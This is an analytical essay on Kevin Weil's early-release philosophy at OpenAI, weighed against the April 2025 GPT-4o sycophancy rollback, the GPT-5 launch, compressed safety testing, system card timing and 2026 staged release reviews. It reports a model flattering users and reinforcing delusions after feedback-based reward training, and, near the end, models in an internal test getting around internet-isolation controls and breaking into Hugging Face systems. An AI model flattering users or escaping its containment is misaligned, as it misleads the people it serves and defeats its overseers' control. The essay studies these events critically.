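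Weil deliberately kept the number of product managers low. OpenAI had about 25, according to Lenny's Podcast, when its total staff was in the thousands. Too many product managers, he said, would "fill the world with decks and ideas versus execution". He preferred to give each one slightly too many engineers, which left no time for micromanagement. He looked for people who acted without waiting for permission, could live with ambiguity and made sure someone decided when everyone else was hesitating. They also had to get on with researchers, who did not report to them. He admitted that junior product managers sometimes struggled because nobody had time to define their work.

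The Codex team closely matched this description. In his July 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen counted about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and one product manager. They built the product in seven weeks from the first line of code. Before OpenAI committed to a launch, three or four rival prototypes were circulating inside the company. Small groups usually started such projects without asking anyone. When the team needed help to meet its deadline, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day.

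Weil said OpenAI wrote a year-long strategy and quarterly roadmaps, but he did not believe "for a second" that it would ship what was in them. He still found planning useful because it made teams consider what had worked and check whether they needed anything from the infrastructure or research groups. He expected to throw out the plan about halfway through. French-Owen's essay suggests that even this much planning was fairly new. When he arrived in May 2024, a month before Weil, and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him it didn't exist. He added that it now did. OpenAI therefore became somewhat more orderly during Weil's tenure, though French-Owen did not say who was responsible.

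Rachitsky asked whether Weil or Altman reviewed everything before it went out. Weil replied that there were product reviews for key projects but no fixed ritual, because he never wanted a team "blocked on launching something waiting for a review with me or Sam". He said that his travelling or Altman being busy was "a bad reason for us not to ship", but that the two of them closely watched the biggest projects.

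French-Owen wrote that senior leaders, including "kw" (presumably Weil), regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI used for nearly all its business.

All this freedom caused problems. French-Owen found half a dozen separate code libraries for the same kinds of job, automated tests that often broke, and a central program that had become "a bit of a dumping ground". He blamed this partly on the company growing from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year. He also warned against treating OpenAI as a single place, because some teams worked at full speed all the time and others kept a steady pace. His account is the most useful check on Weil's because he had left the company and described its problems as well as its successes, though he remained fond of it.

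Weil called OpenAI's model names "absolutely atrocious", citing o3-mini-high, but said that fixing them was not a priority. He was also disappointed by how little AI had changed his own work, and said that his self of five years earlier would still have recognised the job. He thought teams should be showing each other working prototypes made with AI in half an hour instead of static designs. OpenAI's head of human resources had built herself an internal tool that way, so he thought the product staff had no excuse for not doing the same.

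Turley pushed for speed even harder than Weil did. He asked whether projects were "maximally accelerated" so often that OpenAI had a Slack emoji for it. He told Rachitsky that the question was meant to separate what a team had to do now from what could wait. He made an exception for safety, where he said OpenAI had "an immense amount of process". Before releasing a new frontier model, the company had to have testers attack it, write a system card and get outside review, and Turley thought it important to keep that work separate from the pace of ordinary product development.

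## The case for releasing early, and its tests

Weil's preference for fast launches rested on an older OpenAI policy called iterative deployment, which meant releasing AI early and in steps, and learning from its use. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages over nine months. In April 2023, *Our approach to AI safety*, a post by the company, argued that laboratory work could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a model, so OpenAI had to learn from real use.

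In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI explained that it had treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model itself warranted, as practice for the sudden arrival of AGI. It had since come to expect a series of smaller steps, in which it would learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

In April 2025, Weil argued for releasing models early because OpenAI and the public were learning about them together. According to Lenny Distilled, a digest of Lenny's Podcast, he said it was "way better to ship something even when you don't know" everything it can do, and then improve it in public. In August, a host of Moonshots asked how OpenAI decided how much of its technology to hold back, and whether it was metering it out. "Not really," Weil said. He said OpenAI wanted to get AI to people "as soon as we feel like it's ready", and that the more advanced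 work inside the company was still research. He added that OpenAI obviously wanted to do this safely, and called safety "its own sort of guard".

Weil argues that OpenAI should release early and often instead of perfecting its products in private, because nobody can fully know what a model can do before its release and public use reveals things that testing misses. His argument also assumes that safety checks separately guard against releasing something dangerous.

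Even if all three premises are true, they don't settle how early a release should be or how many people should get it, since a trial with a few thousand volunteers is also public use. Weil's best answer is the size of ChatGPT's audience. Once 700 million people have a model, he said, they test it "in all kinds of new ways". If a fault turns up once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, while 700 million users with one conversation each would run into it about 700 times. That is a good reason to expect surprises after a launch, but it also means that hundreds of people would encounter the fault.

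Weil was optimistic when interviewers raised public fears. In the April interview on Lenny's Podcast, he credited technology with most of the long-run improvement in people's lives. He accepted that AI would cause temporary disruption and hurt some individuals, said that a good average result was not enough, and suggested ChatGPT for learning new skills. In August, one of the hosts worried that people would lose their sense of purpose once AI did everything for them. Weil almost certainly gave the reply, which was that people would not "sit back and, you know, eat grapes", because they had always used saved time for more interesting things. The transcript in *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (2025) attributes this reply to the host Peter Diamandis, but its speaker labels are partly swapped.

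Both answers are about work and purpose. Early release has more to do with accidents and misuse, and Weil relied on the separate guard for those.

### Unknown abilities

Not knowing what a model can do is also a reason to withhold it. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), which OpenAI staff helped to write, starts from almost the same premise as Weil but favours more caution. It warns that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, that misuse is hard to stop after a model is released, and that abilities are hard to contain once they spread.

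The best reply is that OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change or withdraw a model within days. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the surprises should also be small. This argument works for an irritating personality or a clumsy feature. It is much weaker for severe harm, because withdrawing a model does not undo what someone has already learned or done with it. It also gets weaker as products start to act for people, the change Weil was describing in June 2025, because a user can ignore a bad answer but may not be able to stop an agent before it sends an email.

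OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, barred the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The rule still allowed Weil's early-release approach for ordinary products, but OpenAI had to assess the most dangerous capabilities before release.

Weil was right that testing can never find everything, but longer testing can find more. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

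### What OpenAI learned from its users

The clearest test of Weil's faith in public feedback came two weeks after the April interview appeared. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

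Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that account "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure.

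The second account explained that OpenAI improves a model partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score its answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

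OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account identifies who made it, and there is no public evidence that Weil did.

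The episode supports Weil's claim that public use reveals what testing misses, since the public noticed within a weekend a fault that the formal tests had not caught. But the trial users were also members of the public, and their approval helped to get the update released. People rated individual answers well and objected when they saw the pattern. Feedback helped to find the fault, but using it as a training target was harmful, and Weil's account of the loop between users and models did not distinguish between these uses.

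In Weil's defence, OpenAI did learn from the mistake. It said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users opt in to trying updates early. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarised the lesson as testing a model's behaviour like any other safety risk. Almost all of these changes meant doing more before a release, so OpenAI largely learned from releasing early that it should check more carefully first.

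Withdrawing the update did not undo all the harm either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cited a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argued that the update had made an existing problem much worse. In July a New York Times article about users who had spiralled after long conversations with a chatbot prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) to compare OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions. These reports are serious, but they do not show how common such cases were.

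When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning, which upset many users. Some had built their work around the older models, and others were attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. The router that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow models failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Altman said within a day that paying customers could have GPT-4o back, and later called the sudden removal a mistake.

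Weil told Moonshots that OpenAI had got "a couple things" wrong, such as a personality that was "a little bit wooden". OpenAI had quickly shipped a warmer version. He said the feedback came from Reddit, Twitter, LinkedIn, customer support, friends and usage data. Plus upgrades had surged, and an executive who looked only at those would have thought the launch a complete success.

This case supports Weil's argument more than the April case does. OpenAI heard a complaint that its tests had not predicted and dealt with it in about a week. But the worst of the reaction was to the removal of the old models, a product decision that had little to do with any unknown ability of GPT-5. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o available for a few months and learned just as much about the new model.

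Making GPT-5 warmer, as users had asked, also risked bringing back the sycophancy of April. OpenAI had trained the model to be less sycophantic, and reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on a test designed to provoke them. That training may partly explain why users found the model cold. But by August OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, which it had lacked in April, and it said that sycophancy had not risen after the change.

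### Safety as a separate guard

When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he directly challenged the idea that safety worked independently of products at OpenAI. Leike had co-led the team working on how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. As a senior insider he was well placed to judge, but he criticized the company's priorities in general and did not name a particular unsafe launch. He left before Weil joined the company, so his criticism was not about anything Weil did.

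Altman and Brockman replied publicly the next day. They defended OpenAI's record and said that delaying releases to meet their safety standard would be acceptable.

OpenAI had planned to give a small group of subscribers access to advanced voice in late June 2024, but on 25 June it said it needed another month to reach its "bar to launch". It wanted to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its computers for millions of people talking at once. The trial began on 30 July.

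Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that safety checks can delay a product, though safety was only one of OpenAI's reasons for waiting. It also shows that private testing can find strange faults. Before the release, testers found that the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice, and OpenAI added a system to catch this. Weil had been in the job for about two weeks when OpenAI announced the delay, and no source credits him with the decision.

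Competition makes it harder to keep safety checks separate from the pressure to release quickly. When the Moonshots hosts asked where the world would be without OpenAI, Weil praised competition from Google, Anthropic and others as a "motivation for us to also go faster". He was talking about the benefits to customers, but pressure to go faster also gives a company a reason to cut safety testing, which takes time.

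On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. They also complained that OpenAI ran some safety tests on versions that predated the released model.

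OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the versions it tested were basically the same as those it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation is a fair but partial answer, since a computer can run a fixed set of questions in hours but is less help in open-ended searches for problems nobody has anticipated. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, said when o3 came out that it had tested the model over a relatively short time.

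Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published the revised framework, which allowed it to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The Decoder noted that OpenAI could do so only if the overall level of risk did not increase. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described the change as a sign of growing pressure to release models quickly.

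Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversaw those decisions. The safety process was separate, and OpenAI's safety staff did not report to Weil, which counts in favour of his description. But they reported to Altman, who was also responsible for the products.

OpenAI's caution sometimes had real effects. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence, and so accepted extra safeguards that it could have avoided by waiting for proof.

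### When the system cards came out

System cards offer a simple check on whether OpenAI's safety work kept up with its launches. An outsider can judge a model's safety much better with a system card than without one, though the card doesn't prove that the tests were thorough.

| Launch | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
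| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Same day |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI usually published system cards on time during Weil's tenure. GPT-4o came out before he joined, and its system card appeared nine days after the advanced voice trial began but well before the feature's wide release.

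The delay with deep research is harder to excuse. Customers on the Pro plan used a new kind of agent for 23 days before OpenAI published its safety results, in which the company rated the agent medium risk. OpenAI had limited the release to its most expensive plan, which exposed far fewer people, but they were still paying customers using a finished feature.

OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, a model for developers. It told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do. This reasoning has some merit, since the more capable o3 came out two days later with a full card. The following month, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it put some of the model's safety results on a new web page. But the sycophantic update to GPT-4o was not a new frontier model either, and OpenAI had expected its effects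 to be so subtle that it did not announce the update in advance. If OpenAI saves its fullest reporting for its most capable models, it can miss a harmful change to an existing one.

Some of this reporting is now also required by law. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that covers model reporting, risk assessment and incident response, and explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

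### Release reviews in 2026

OpenAI's process had become much stricter by November 2026, seven months after Weil left the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each wider stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

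During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI monitors all of that use. Before a public release, it runs more tests, including external tests of the most capable models, and publishes a system card for its most advanced models. After release, it looks for misuse that its automatic blocks have missed.

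This arrangement keeps much of Weil's argument. OpenAI still releases in steps and still expects real use to reveal what tests miss, but its own staff now get access before the public. The role of safety has changed more. Weil had described safety as a limit on a company that otherwise wanted to release as early as it could. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described safeguards that guide the pace of development itself. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

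One reason was Astra, a forthcoming model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that a suitably equipped Astra could discover unknown security flaws and devise attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing it at every stage. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Releasing such a model to learn what it can do would be reckless, so OpenAI had to determine its abilities before release.

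The other reason was an accident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI had not released and had no plans to release. Weil and his critics had not dwelt on this kind of accident in 2025, when they mostly argued about when a model should reach the public.

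OpenAI has not finished building the new process. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI firmly requires reviews before each wider stage, but the standard of proof it wants for them is still a goal. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on the framework.
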